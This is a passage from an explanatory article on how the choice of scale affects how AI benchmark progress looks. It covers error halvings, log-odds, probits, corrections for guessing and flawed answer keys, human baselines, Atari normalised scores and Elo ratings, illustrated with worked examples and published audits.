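Flawed questions can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose 4 questions in every 100 have wrong answer keys, so a model that answers them correctly is always marked wrong. On the other 96, the best model makes 32 errors in the first year, then 16, 8, 4 and 2. Its measured error rate goes from 36 percent to 20, 12, 8 and 6. True errors halve every year, but the measured gains are 0.85, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.42 halvings. The gains in percentage points are the same with or without the flawed questions, so raw percentages don't have this problem. It matters most near the ceiling, where people are most likely to switch to error rates. Correcting for it requires an estimate of how many answer keys are wrong.

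Relative reductions in error can also be misleading when compared across benchmarks. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the newer model gained 1.4 points on both GPQA Diamond and DeepSWE. Its errors fell by 26 percent on the first and 5 percent on the second, because it started with far fewer errors on GPQA Diamond. The 26 percent reduction comes from only about three questions, so a few lucky answers or disputed answer keys could change it a lot.

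Successive percentage reductions can't simply be added. Three reductions of 50 percent give a total reduction of 87.5 percent. A reduction of 90 percent also sounds only slightly better than one of 80 percent, but it leaves half as many errors. Converting a reduction *R* into halvings, with −log₂(1 − *R*), avoids both problems. A reduction of 80 percent equals 2.3 halvings, and one of 90 percent equals 3.3.

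The logarithmic error scale hardly changes when accuracy is low. A model that improves from 1 to 10 percent accuracy solves ten times as many problems, but its error rate only falls from 99 to 90 percent, which is 0.14 halvings. An improvement from 98 to 99 percent counts for about seven times as much. On a hard new benchmark, the scale would therefore show almost no progress while models learn to solve their first problems. The argument about chains doesn't justify giving these early gains so little weight. Between 1 and 10 percent accuracy, −ln *p* falls from 4.6 to 2.3, so the chain length in the formula doubles. Halving the error rate approximately doubles the chain length only when errors are rare.

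The scale behaves so differently at its two ends because it is not symmetric between success and failure. Suppose an email filter improves from blocking 90 percent of malicious messages to blocking 95 percent. Its error rate has halved, so it has gained one unit. The attackers' failure rate on the same messages has risen from 90 to 95 percent, so they have lost only 0.08 units. Unlike an exam, a contest between two sides has no obvious choice of which outcome is the error, so the same change can look large or negligible depending on whose failures the analyst counts.

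## Log-odds of a correct answer

The log-odds scale avoids this problem because it treats success and failure symmetrically. It takes the odds of a correct answer from the first section and replaces them with their natural logarithm:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*)

The log-odds, or logit, is zero at 50 percent, positive above that and negative below. Swapping right and wrong answers changes only its sign. In the email filter example, the defenders gain 0.75 and the attackers lose 0.75.

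When accuracy is low, ln(1 − *p*) is close to zero, so log-odds behave like the logarithm of accuracy. When accuracy is high, ln *p* is close to zero, so they behave like minus the logarithm of the error rate. Doubling a very low accuracy therefore adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, and so does halving a very low error rate. The rise from 1 to 10 percent, which is very small on the logarithmic error scale, adds 2.4, the same as a rise from 90 to 99 percent. Log-odds grow without limit as accuracy approaches 100 percent and fall without limit as it approaches zero.

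An S-curve is nearly straight in the middle, so every ten-point step in accuracy between 30 and 70 percent adds 0.41 or 0.44 to the log-odds. The step from 80 to 90 percent adds 0.81.

| Year | Best score | Log-odds | Gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | −0.41 | | |
| 2 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.98 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 90% | 2.20 | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 95% | 2.94 | 0.75 | 2.11 |

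The last gain is 92 percent as large as the first in log-odds but a quarter as large in percentage points, and most people would call the log-odds plot a straight line.

### When log-odds track ability

That straight line means steady growth in ability only if log-odds rise in proportion to ability. Suppose the chance of success depends on the gap between the model's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*, and follows a logistic curve:

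*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*a* − *d*)))

Here *k* is the discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Dividing *p* by 1 − *p* gives e^(*k*(*a* − *d*)), and taking the logarithm leaves *k*(*a* − *d*). If all the questions have the same difficulty and discrimination, each unit of ability adds *k* to the log-odds, whatever the starting score. Ability in the example would then have grown at a nearly constant rate.

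The logistic curve is an assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adopts it as a smooth version of the straight-line rule described earlier. *EdgeBench* (2026) derives the same curve for agents that learn from an environment over time. It assumes that the score *x* grows, per unit of logarithmic time, at a rate proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), so growth is fastest when *x* is one half. It follows that the log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of time. This may explain the curve's shape, but the growth rule is itself an assumption, and *EdgeBench* doesn't apply it to every kind of learning.

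### Mixed questions bend the line

Real benchmarks contain questions of different difficulty, which can make steady progress look like acceleration. For example, a test might have an easy half, at difficulty −3, and a hard half, at difficulty 3, with a discrimination of 1 for every question. The best model's ability might start at 0 and grow by one unit a year.

| Ability | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test | Log-odds of whole test | Gain |
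|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 50.0% | 0 | |
| 1 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 26.9% | 63.1% | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 74.9% | 1.09 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 73.1% | 86.5% | 1.86 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 2.76 | 0.90 |

The log-odds of each question rise by exactly 1 each year, but the yearly gain in the log-odds of the overall score more than quadruples. At the start, the model gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so extra ability changes few answers. Later it begins to get the hard half right, and the score rises faster. Averaging the log-odds of the individual questions, instead of taking the log-odds of the average score, would have shown the steady growth.

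Medical statisticians call this problem noncollapsibility. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give the example of a treatment that multiplies every patient's odds of some outcome by 10. Because the patients' odds without treatment vary enormously, the treatment multiplies the odds for the group as a whole by only about 1.6. Similarly, a new model could improve by 2.3 in log-odds on every question but by only 0.47 on the benchmark as a whole. This gap is smaller when the questions are closer in difficulty. Differences in percentage points don't have this problem, because the change in the average score is always the average of the changes on each question.

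Log-odds gains can also be uneven when ability grows steadily. For the two tests of the same skill in the section on raw percentages, the first three gains on the bunched test are 1.56, 2.77 and 1.56 in log-odds. Some mixtures of question difficulties do make the log-odds of the whole score linear in ability. For instance, the relationship is exactly linear if models solve questions strictly in order of difficulty and the difficulties follow a logistic distribution. But an analyst can't tell from overall scores alone whether a benchmark is like this. With results for each question, the analyst can estimate ability directly, as item response theory does.

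### Other S-shaped curves

Even with identical questions, the curve that links ability to success need not be logistic. The best-known alternative is the probit, which converts accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve and, like log-odds, treats success and failure symmetrically. Two asymmetric alternatives are the complementary log-log, ln(−ln(1 − *p*)), which stretches the bottom of the scale more than the top, and the log-log, −ln(−ln *p*), which does the reverse. The log-log straightens the S-shaped Gompertz curve. It also equals the logarithm of the chain length in the previous section, apart from an added constant, so anyone who accepts the argument about independent steps has a reason to use it.

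| Scale | Yearly gains in the example | Last gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20, 20, 10, 5 | 0.25 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.58, 0.56, 0.36, 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Probit | 0.51, 0.59, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Log-odds | 0.81, 0.98, 0.81, 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Log-log (Gompertz) | 0.58, 0.83, 0.75, 0.72 | 1.23 |

The conclusion that progress is nearly steady therefore depends on choosing the logistic curve over similar curves. Log-odds and probits are almost proportional when accuracy is near 50 percent, but they diverge as it approaches 0 or 100 percent. Cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, then to 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent, adds 2.40, 2.31 and 2.30 in log-odds, but 1.04, 0.76 and 0.63 in probits.

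Benchmark data rarely show clearly which curve is right. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fitted logistic curves, Gompertz curves and straight lines to the frontier on five benchmarks, with seven to ten points each, and compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. By this measure, the logistic curve fitted best on the knowledge test MMLU and on GPQA Diamond, the Gompertz on the programming test HumanEval, and the straight line on two mathematics benchmarks. On all five, the scores of the logistic and Gompertz curves were within 1.3 points of each other, which is too close to choose between them. The logistic curve for GPQA Diamond levelled off at 92 percent, which models have since passed.

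Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, compared transformations by how well they help predict missing scores. They collected results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. With their preferred method, the median error was 4.62 percentage points using either log-odds or probits, and 4.66 using only each model's rank on each benchmark. Because ranks predict almost as well without containing any information about distances, accurate predictions in log-odds are little evidence that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability.

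### Do scores follow logistic curves?

Researchers have mostly tested logistic curves against the computing power used in training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that early work by Owen (2024) found that a logistic curve most accurately described the relationship between a model's scale and its benchmark score. If the log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of computing power, they also rise linearly over time when computing power grows exponentially, as with a power law.

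Model families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) accounted for this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by summarising each model's results on standard benchmarks in three numbers. They assumed that the model's log-odds of a correct answer on a new task were a weighted sum of those numbers. They fitted this relationship to 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and used it to predict the scores of 30 models trained with more.

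The predictions were accurate even on tasks where earlier researchers had reported that abilities appear suddenly. With more models to fill the gaps, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth S-curves. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models. The predictions were again accurate. Computing power alone predicted performance much less accurately across model families.

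*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) later compared a logistic curve with other shapes. It used thousands of models and six benchmarks to estimate, for each level of computing power, the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed. A logistic curve fitted about as well as a much more flexible one. It did slightly better on newer models, where the share of models below the line was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, against 2.4 for the flexible curve and 3.6 for a constant that ignored computing power. This supports an S-shape, but the logistic curve had an adjustable floor and ceiling, so ordinary log-odds would not necessarily follow a straight line. In mathematics, newer models also kept beating the scores that older ones had reached with the same computing power, so a stable curve can't be assumed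 against either computing power or time.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to older models and used them to predict the best scores of newer ones on six benchmarks. A logistic curve based only on release date had a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 8.2 points when they first projected a general measure of capability in a straight line and then used a logistic curve to convert it to a benchmark score.

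They also forecast that the best AI agents would solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by January 2026, and thought this might be too conservative. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists milestones of 76.8 percent in November 2025 and 85.1 percent in April 2026, so the forecast was a few months too early.

Kaliaperumal fitted a straight line to the log-odds of 14 SWE-bench Verified scores and found that they rose by 1.76 a year, meaning the odds of solving a problem grew about 5.8-fold a year. The line accounted for 78 percent of the variation. However, the log-odds of the listed milestones rose faster in the later period. The best score went from 49.0 percent in October 2024 to 76.8 percent in November 2025 and 97.0 percent in July 2026. The yearly rate in log-odds roughly tripled between the two periods, from about 1.1 to 3.4, while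 the rate in percentage points rose only from 26 to 30.

Some of this may come from the benchmark. Its problems vary in difficulty, and the two-part test above shows that mixing difficulties can produce a large acceleration in log-odds even when ability grows at a constant rate. The scores also combine developers' own results with independent ones.

Log-odds on one benchmark can also be checked against a different measure of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used them to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons for models left out of the fit. GPQA Diamond explained 75 percent of the variation, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62 percent. SWE-bench Verified gave worse predictions than guessing the average for every model.

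Forecasts can also assume that log-odds rise linearly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of how well AI performs labour-market tasks, makes this assumption when it projects success rates. The resulting S-curves follow from the assumption, so they add no evidence for it.

### Noise near the top

A benchmark score is an estimate, because the designers could have picked other questions of the same kind. As Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To convert it to log-odds, multiply by the slope of the log-odds curve, which is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)):

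standard error of log-odds ≈ 1 / √(*n* · *p* · (1 − *p*))

With 200 questions, the standard error falls from 3.5 percentage points at 50 percent accuracy to 1.5 at 95 percent. In log-odds it rises from 0.14 to 0.32, because the scale magnifies small differences near 100 percent accuracy, including those due to chance.

If the benchmark in the example has 200 questions, the last gain is 0.75 with a standard error of 0.40. The 95 percent interval runs from about zero to 1.5, so progress in the final year could have been almost zero or nearly twice the usual amount. The change from the previous year's gain is −0.06 with a standard error of 0.60, so we can't tell from these scores whether progress slowed, held steady or even sped up.

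The slowdown is clear in percentage points. The gain between years 2 and 3 was 15 points larger than the last gain, with a standard error of about 5. In log-odds, the same two gains differ by 0.23, with a standard error of 0.46. The answers are equally noisy on both scales, but the slowdown is much smaller relative to that noise in log-odds, so it is harder to detect.

Reducing the standard error of the last gain to 0.1 would take about 3,200 questions. Comparing the two models question by question reduces the error without adding questions. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so part of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the standard error would fall from 0.40 to 0.29. Related questions increase the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error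 was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

### Scores of 0 and 100 percent

Log-odds are infinite at 100 percent and minus infinity at zero. The usual standard error for the percentage shrinks to zero at both ends, which would wrongly imply that a model with a perfect score could never make a mistake. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval, which keeps a nonzero width at both ends, and a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. The Bayesian estimate amounts to adding one right and one wrong answer to the results.

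If a model answers all 200 questions correctly, adding one correct and one incorrect answer gives log-odds of 5.3. Adding half of each, another common correction, gives 6.0. Some analysts, such as Zeng and Papailiopoulos, instead move the score slightly away from the limit. A cap of 99.9 percent would give 6.9. The choice of correction can therefore change the final gain by more than a typical year's progress in the example. The result also depends on the number of questions, since adding one of each to a perfect score on 20 questions gives only 3.0.

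The Bayesian 95 percent interval for the perfect score on 200 questions runs from 4.0 to 9.0, which is wider than the four-year rise in the example. A perfect score is safer to plot as a lower limit than as a point. Logistic regression can fit a trend line directly to the counts of right and wrong answers, so perfect scores need no correction. It also gives less weight to scores near 0 or 100 percent, where log-odds are least certain.

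## Scores corrected for guessing, flawed questions and human performance

Log-odds treat 0 and 100 percent as the two ends of the scale, but on many benchmarks the real range is narrower. Random guessing earns about 25 percent on four-option questions, which is the chance level. Even a perfect test-taker would score less than 100 percent if some answer keys are wrong, and the most it could get is the ceiling. Analysts allow for such limits by rescaling the score between two reference points:

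corrected score = (*s* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*)

Here *s* is the raw score, *L* is the low reference and *H* is the high reference, so the corrected score is 0 at *L* and 1 at *H*. The references can be the chance level and the ceiling, or the scores of random play and a human player.

This rescaling changes only the unit and the zero, so it can't change the shape of a single benchmark's curve. With a 25 percent chance level, the example's yearly gains of 20, 20, 10 and 5 points become 27, 27, 13 and 7, and the last gain is still a quarter of the first. The choice of reference scores matters when an analyst then applies a non-linear transformation or compares several benchmarks.

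### Log-odds after a correction

When the corrected score goes into the log-odds formula, *H* − *L* cancels and leaves

ln((*s* − *L*) / (*H* − *s*))

The yearly gains in the example then depend on the corrections:

| Year | No correction | 25% chance level | 97% ceiling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.25 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
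| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

Without a correction, progress is nearly steady. Subtracting chance makes it appear to slow, because this stretches the bottom of the scale, where the first score of 40 percent is only 15 points above chance. Setting a ceiling of 97 percent instead makes it appear to speed up, because the last score is only two points below that ceiling. With both corrections, progress is roughly steady again.

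The correction for guessing follows from assuming that a model knows a share *m* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, with a chance *c* of being right. Its score *s* is then *m* + (1 − *m*)*c*. Solving for *m* gives (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), which is the general formula with *L* = *c* and *H* = 1. In the first year of the example, the model would know 20 percent of the answers and get another 20 percent right by luck.

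Real models don't always guess like this. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a better chance than 25 percent. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, point out that the floor can also be below the chance level, when a wrong option attracts many models. They gave each question its own floor and ceiling, which turns the logistic curve of the previous section into

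*p* = *L* + (*H* − *L*) / (1 + e^(−*k*(*a* − *d*)))

If this curve is right, the corrected log-odds equal *k*(*a* − *d*) and rise linearly with ability, while the uncorrected ones do not. Anyone who uses log-odds because of the logistic curve therefore has good reason to correct for guessing first. Some benchmarks need no correction for guessing. Epoch AI notes that FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing earns about zero.

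The ceiling is harder to handle, because a small error in it has a large effect on scores near the top. With the 25 percent chance level, the example's last gain is 1.05 if the ceiling is 98 percent, 1.33 if it is 97 and 1.87 if it is 96. Over the same range, the first gain only rises from 1.27 to 1.29. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a one-point change in the ceiling corresponds to the answer keys of just two questions. If the estimated ceiling were below 95 percent, the last score would exceed it and its log-odds would be undefined.

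Corrections also magnify noise. With 200 questions, the standard error of the last gain rises from 0.40 in plain log-odds to 0.86 with both corrections, so the largest gain in the table's last column is also the least certain.

Epoch AI corrected for both limits when it built an index from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that it scored by classification accuracy. Some of the questions have a substantial guessing rate, and on some of them even the best possible answer falls short of full marks. Epoch AI took both values from the benchmark itself and computed

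max(0, (raw − guessing) / (max − guessing))

It then fitted an item response model to the results. The outer "max" replaces every score below the guessing rate with zero, which keeps the values in a usable range but introduces a small bias. A model that only guesses will score above the guessing rate on some attempts and below it on others, so counting the low results as zero makes its average positive. The weakest models therefore look slightly better than they are, which could make early progress look a little slower.

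### Flawed questions and the ceiling

Unlike WeirdML, most benchmarks don't come with ceilings, so someone has to estimate them by checking the answers. Gema, Leang and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), labelled a sample of MMLU questions by hand and confirmed errors against the original source where they could find it. In the virology section, 57 percent of the questions they analysed contained errors. Their estimate for MMLU as a whole was 6.49 percent, according to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model. The audit in *Jais 3* removed 5.3 percent of 69,168 questions from Arabic benchmarks, but the share ranged from 0.6 to 18.2 percent across benchmarks. A standard allowance for flawed questions would therefore be wrong for most benchmarks.

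Very hard questions are also hard to check. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7 percent of FrontierMath problems had errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent, but used 10 percent as a cautious figure. In May 2026 it reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June revision corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42 percent in total, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Charts made before that revision, such as the April 2026 version of Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), show scores on the uncorrected test.

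In October 2025, Epoch AI guessed that the models of the time could solve at most 70 percent of the problems, however often they tried. It subtracted 10 percent for flawed problems from the remaining 30 and concluded that 20 percent were probably sound but too hard for the models. With the revised error rate of 42 percent, the same subtraction gives a negative number, so either models could solve some of the flawed problems or the 70 percent was too high.

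On other benchmarks, models can often get credit for flawed questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent), mostly tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, so an analyst might have set the ceiling at 83.6 percent.

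The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, which OpenAI described as a slowdown. This gain is 0.35 in plain log-odds but 1.25 when the ceiling is set at 83.6 percent, which would have made progress look very fast. But in July 2026 the best score on Kaliaperumal's list of milestones was 97.0 percent, above the supposed ceiling.

Part of the explanation may be that models had seen the answers. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes in its reasoning. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions.

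The share of flawed questions, *q*, therefore isn't enough to fix the ceiling. If a perfect test-taker still gets credit on a share *r* of the flawed ones, the ceiling is

*H* = 1 − *q*(1 − *r*)

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, gives an idea of how large *r* can be. OpenAI later audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline flagged 200 as broken, and human reviewers identified 249. By then, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A rate of 80.3 percent is about 587 tasks, but the pipeline left only 531 unflagged, so the best model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 flagged tasks, or 28 percent. By the human count, it passed at least 42 percent of the broken tasks.

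The same is true of Humanity's Last Exam, on a larger scale. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed only 668 of its 2,500 questions as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. If models could score only on the 668, the highest possible score would be 27 percent, about half of what the best models now score. Correcting the questions raised the average accuracy of eight models by 7 to 10 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. The flawed questions were therefore lowering scores, but by much less than one would expect from their number.

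Auditing a benchmark's questions can change models' error rates even when it barely changes their ranking. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on medical questions and had Claude Opus 5.5 check 612 of the answer keys without seeing the models' answers. Removing the 125 questions that Claude found faulty raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed their order. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose from 86.83 to 89.87 percent, so its error rate fell by 23 percent although the model was the same.

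Audits also tend to focus on where models fail. The 612 medical questions included 552 that the leading models disagreed on or that all 12 got wrong, and a random sample of 60 that all 12 got right. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 struggled with. This is an efficient way to find correct answers that earned no credit, but it will miss most of the wrong answers that earned credit, so the corrected scores may be too high. Land and Bikel instead flag a question when stronger models agree with its answer key less often than weaker ones do. They flagged 874 of 19,164 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, which they used as a judge, classified 81 percent of these as mislabelled or a matter of opinion.

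### The gap to human performance

The high reference can be a human score instead of the ceiling. Suppose the frontier score on one test rises from 60 to 75 percent in a year, and people score 90 percent. On another test, it rises from 10 to 40 percent, and people score 95 percent. The gain in percentage points is twice as large on the second test. But the gap to human performance shrank by half on the first test (15 of 30 points) and by only 35 percent on the second (30 of 85), so progress measured this way was faster on the first.

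The ranking reverses again if the low reference is zero instead of the starting score. As a share of the human score, the first test has gone from 67 to 83 percent and the second from 11 to 42. All three comparisons are arithmetically correct. The share of the gap closed is useful for seeing how much of the initial gap to human performance remains, but it favours tests on which models started close to that level.

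Dividing by *H* − *L* also gives more weight in an average to benchmarks with a small gap between the references. This can make average progress appear to speed up or slow down, even though the division has no such effect on any single benchmark. Suppose benchmark A gains 20 points one year and 10 the next, while B gains 10 and then 20. The average gain is 15 points in both years. If the references are 40 points apart on A and 80 apart on B, the average normalised gain falls from 0.31 to 0.25. If the gaps are swapped, it rises from 0.25 to 0.31.

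### Atari games

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains AI agents by trial and error, have dealt with these problems for more than a decade. They test agents on dozens of Atari video games, and each game awards points differently, so the raw scores can't be meaningfully averaged. They usually use the human-normalised score instead, which sets random play at 0 and a human player at 1.

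The size of the unit varies widely between games, according to the standard reference scores listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). In Boxing, random play earns 0.1 points and the human 12.1, so an agent with 60 points is at about 5, or five times the human level. In Krull, random play earns 60 percent of the human score. In Seaquest, random play earns 68.4 points and the human 42,054.7, so an agent needs almost 42,000 more points to gain one unit.

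*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) shows how a few games can dominate the mean score. Two of the algorithms it compares scored above 50 on the game James Bond. In an average over 55 games, that one result adds at least 0.9, while playing every game at human level would give an average of 1. The median avoids this problem but leaves out too much information, since an agent could score zero on almost half the games without changing it.

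Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. They also proposed the optimality gap, the average amount by which an agent falls short of a target such as human level, with no credit for exceeding it. The algorithms' ranking depended on the measure. Recent algorithms typically had higher average scores relative to humans, but seemed to do worse on games where agents were still below human level. Whether the field had progressed therefore depended partly on how much credit an agent should get for beating people by a wider margin.

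Later results can be just as sensitive to the choice of average. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) compares an agent called IMPALA with a variant, IMPALA-Macro. The variant has a higher mean (18.01 versus 16.55) but a lower interquartile mean (2.69 versus 3.17). The 95 percent intervals don't overlap on either measure, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) prefers the interquartile mean because easy games such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull would inflate the mean.

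Scores relative to human performance also depend on which human sets the baseline. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) replaced the usual player's score with the world record for each game. Rainbow, the leading agent they examined, had a median of about 200 percent on the usual scale. Its median was 4.2 percent when measured against the records, and it beat the record in only two of 58 games. The record holders had a median of 4,400 percent on the usual scale.

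Scores also depend on the rules of play. When Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow under stricter rules, which included repeating some of its actions at random, its median fell from 4.20 to 2.61 percent of the records. They note that this drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point improvement from DQN, a well-known earlier agent, to Rainbow. Time limits also affect scores. Researchers often stopped a game after 30 minutes, while players set records over several hours. In easy games where the agent never dies, its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one.

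Some researchers cap the normalised score at 1, as *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does for one of its measures. This stops a few games from dominating the mean. It also changes the shape of a single game's curve, which the general formula alone can't do. An agent that scored 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 in successive years would appear to stop improving after the second year.

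### Charts with human performance at a fixed height

The same kind of scale appears in some of the best-known charts of AI progress. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, plotted popular benchmarks with the initial performance at −1 and human performance at 0:

(*s* − *H*) / (*H* − *s*₀)

where *s*₀ is the first score. Every line starts at the same height and crosses zero when a model matches the human score. The lines for newer benchmarks are much steeper. Models once took decades to pass human performance, and by 2021 they routinely did so within a few years.

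That finding is about dates, so no increasing transformation of the scores can change it. But the number of points models gained in those years differs between benchmarks. If models start at 85 percent on a benchmark where people score 90, a gain of only five points produces a line of full height. Steeper lines could mean that AI is improving faster, that new benchmarks start closer to human performance, or both. Readers would need the starting scores to distinguish these explanations, and the scale removes them.

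The top of such a chart can also be misleading. On a test with a maximum of 100 percent, a line can rise no higher than (100 − *H*)/(*H* − *s*₀). This limit is 0.33 and 0.06 for the two tests described earlier, on which people score 90 and 95 percent. Both lines must flatten just above human level, so the chart could suggest that AI stalls once it catches up with people, even if ability keeps growing at the same rate.

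Kiela and colleagues warned against reading too much into the crossing point, because models that beat people by a benchmark's narrow criteria still failed on simple examples outside it. Leading models at the time scored above 90 percent on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but no more than 50 percent on later rounds of a test whose writers tried to fool them. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the writers selected questions that were hard for AI, whether or not people found them hard. But it does show that the human line on a benchmark's chart applies only to that benchmark's questions.

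It also applies only to the people who took the test. Toromanoff and colleagues call the usual Atari reference player a beginner, Agarwal and colleagues an average human, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* a professional, although all three cite the same original research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) traces its reference scores to professional game testers. These descriptions don't necessarily conflict, since a professional tester may be a beginner at a particular game, but readers will understand "superhuman" quite differently depending on which one they have in mind.

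GPQA has at least three levels of human performance. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with web access scored 34 percent on the full set of 448 questions. Experts scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. The table rescales two models' GPQA Diamond scores against each level, with chance at 0 and the human level at 1. The comparison is rough because the Diamond questions are a harder subset.

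| Human reference | GPT-4 (39%) | GPT-6 Astra (96%) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, 34% | 1.56 | 7.89 |
| Experts, 65% | 0.35 | 1.78 |
| Experts after discounting mistakes, 74% | 0.29 | 1.45 |

Depending on the human reference, GPT-4 was either well above human level when the benchmark came out or about a third of the way there. The newer model's value is about five times GPT-4's in every row, because changing the human reference changes only the unit. Using the people who checked the Diamond questions as the reference wouldn't settle how GPT-4 compared with humans. The designers kept a question only if both of its expert checkers got it right and most of the non-experts got it wrong, so those experts would automatically score 100 percent.

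The human level is useful for dating when models passed the experts, but it is a poor unit for measuring progress after that. With the 65 percent reference, a perfect score on GPQA is only 1.9 times human level, while some Atari agents have exceeded 50 times human level. That difference reflects the two tests' scoring rules and is not a good measure of how far AI has surpassed people in either field. New benchmarks may not have a comparable human level. Epoch AI considers the old way of building reasoning benchmarks obsolete, partly because it relied on short written questions that human experts could answer better than AI.

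## Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings over time

Elo ratings, which come from chess, measure competitors only relative to each other. Unlike a human score, they don't give a chart a fixed point. They also have no maximum, so they can keep rising for as long as new competitors beat old ones.

### From winning odds to Elo points

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive number, its strength, such that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. If the strengths are *A* and *B*, the first competitor wins with probability

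*A* / (*A* + *B*)

A competitor with strength 6 therefore has odds of 3 to 1 against one with strength 2, and wins 75 percent of the time. An Elo rating is a logarithm of strength:

rating = 400 · log₁₀(strength) + constant

The constant disappears when one rating is subtracted from another, which leaves

odds of winning = 10^(lead in points / 400)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points means odds of 1.78 to 1, or a 64 percent chance of winning. One unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, so Elo is the log-odds scale in different units, with an opponent in place of the questions. (The simplest item response models use the same formula and treat each question as an opponent.)

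Suppose the scores in the example were win rates against one fixed opponent with a strength of 1 and a rating of 0.

| Year | Win rate | Strength | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.67 | −70 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.5 | 70 |
| 3 | 80% | 4 | 241 |
| 4 | 90% | 9 | 382 |
| 5 | 95% | 19 | 512 |

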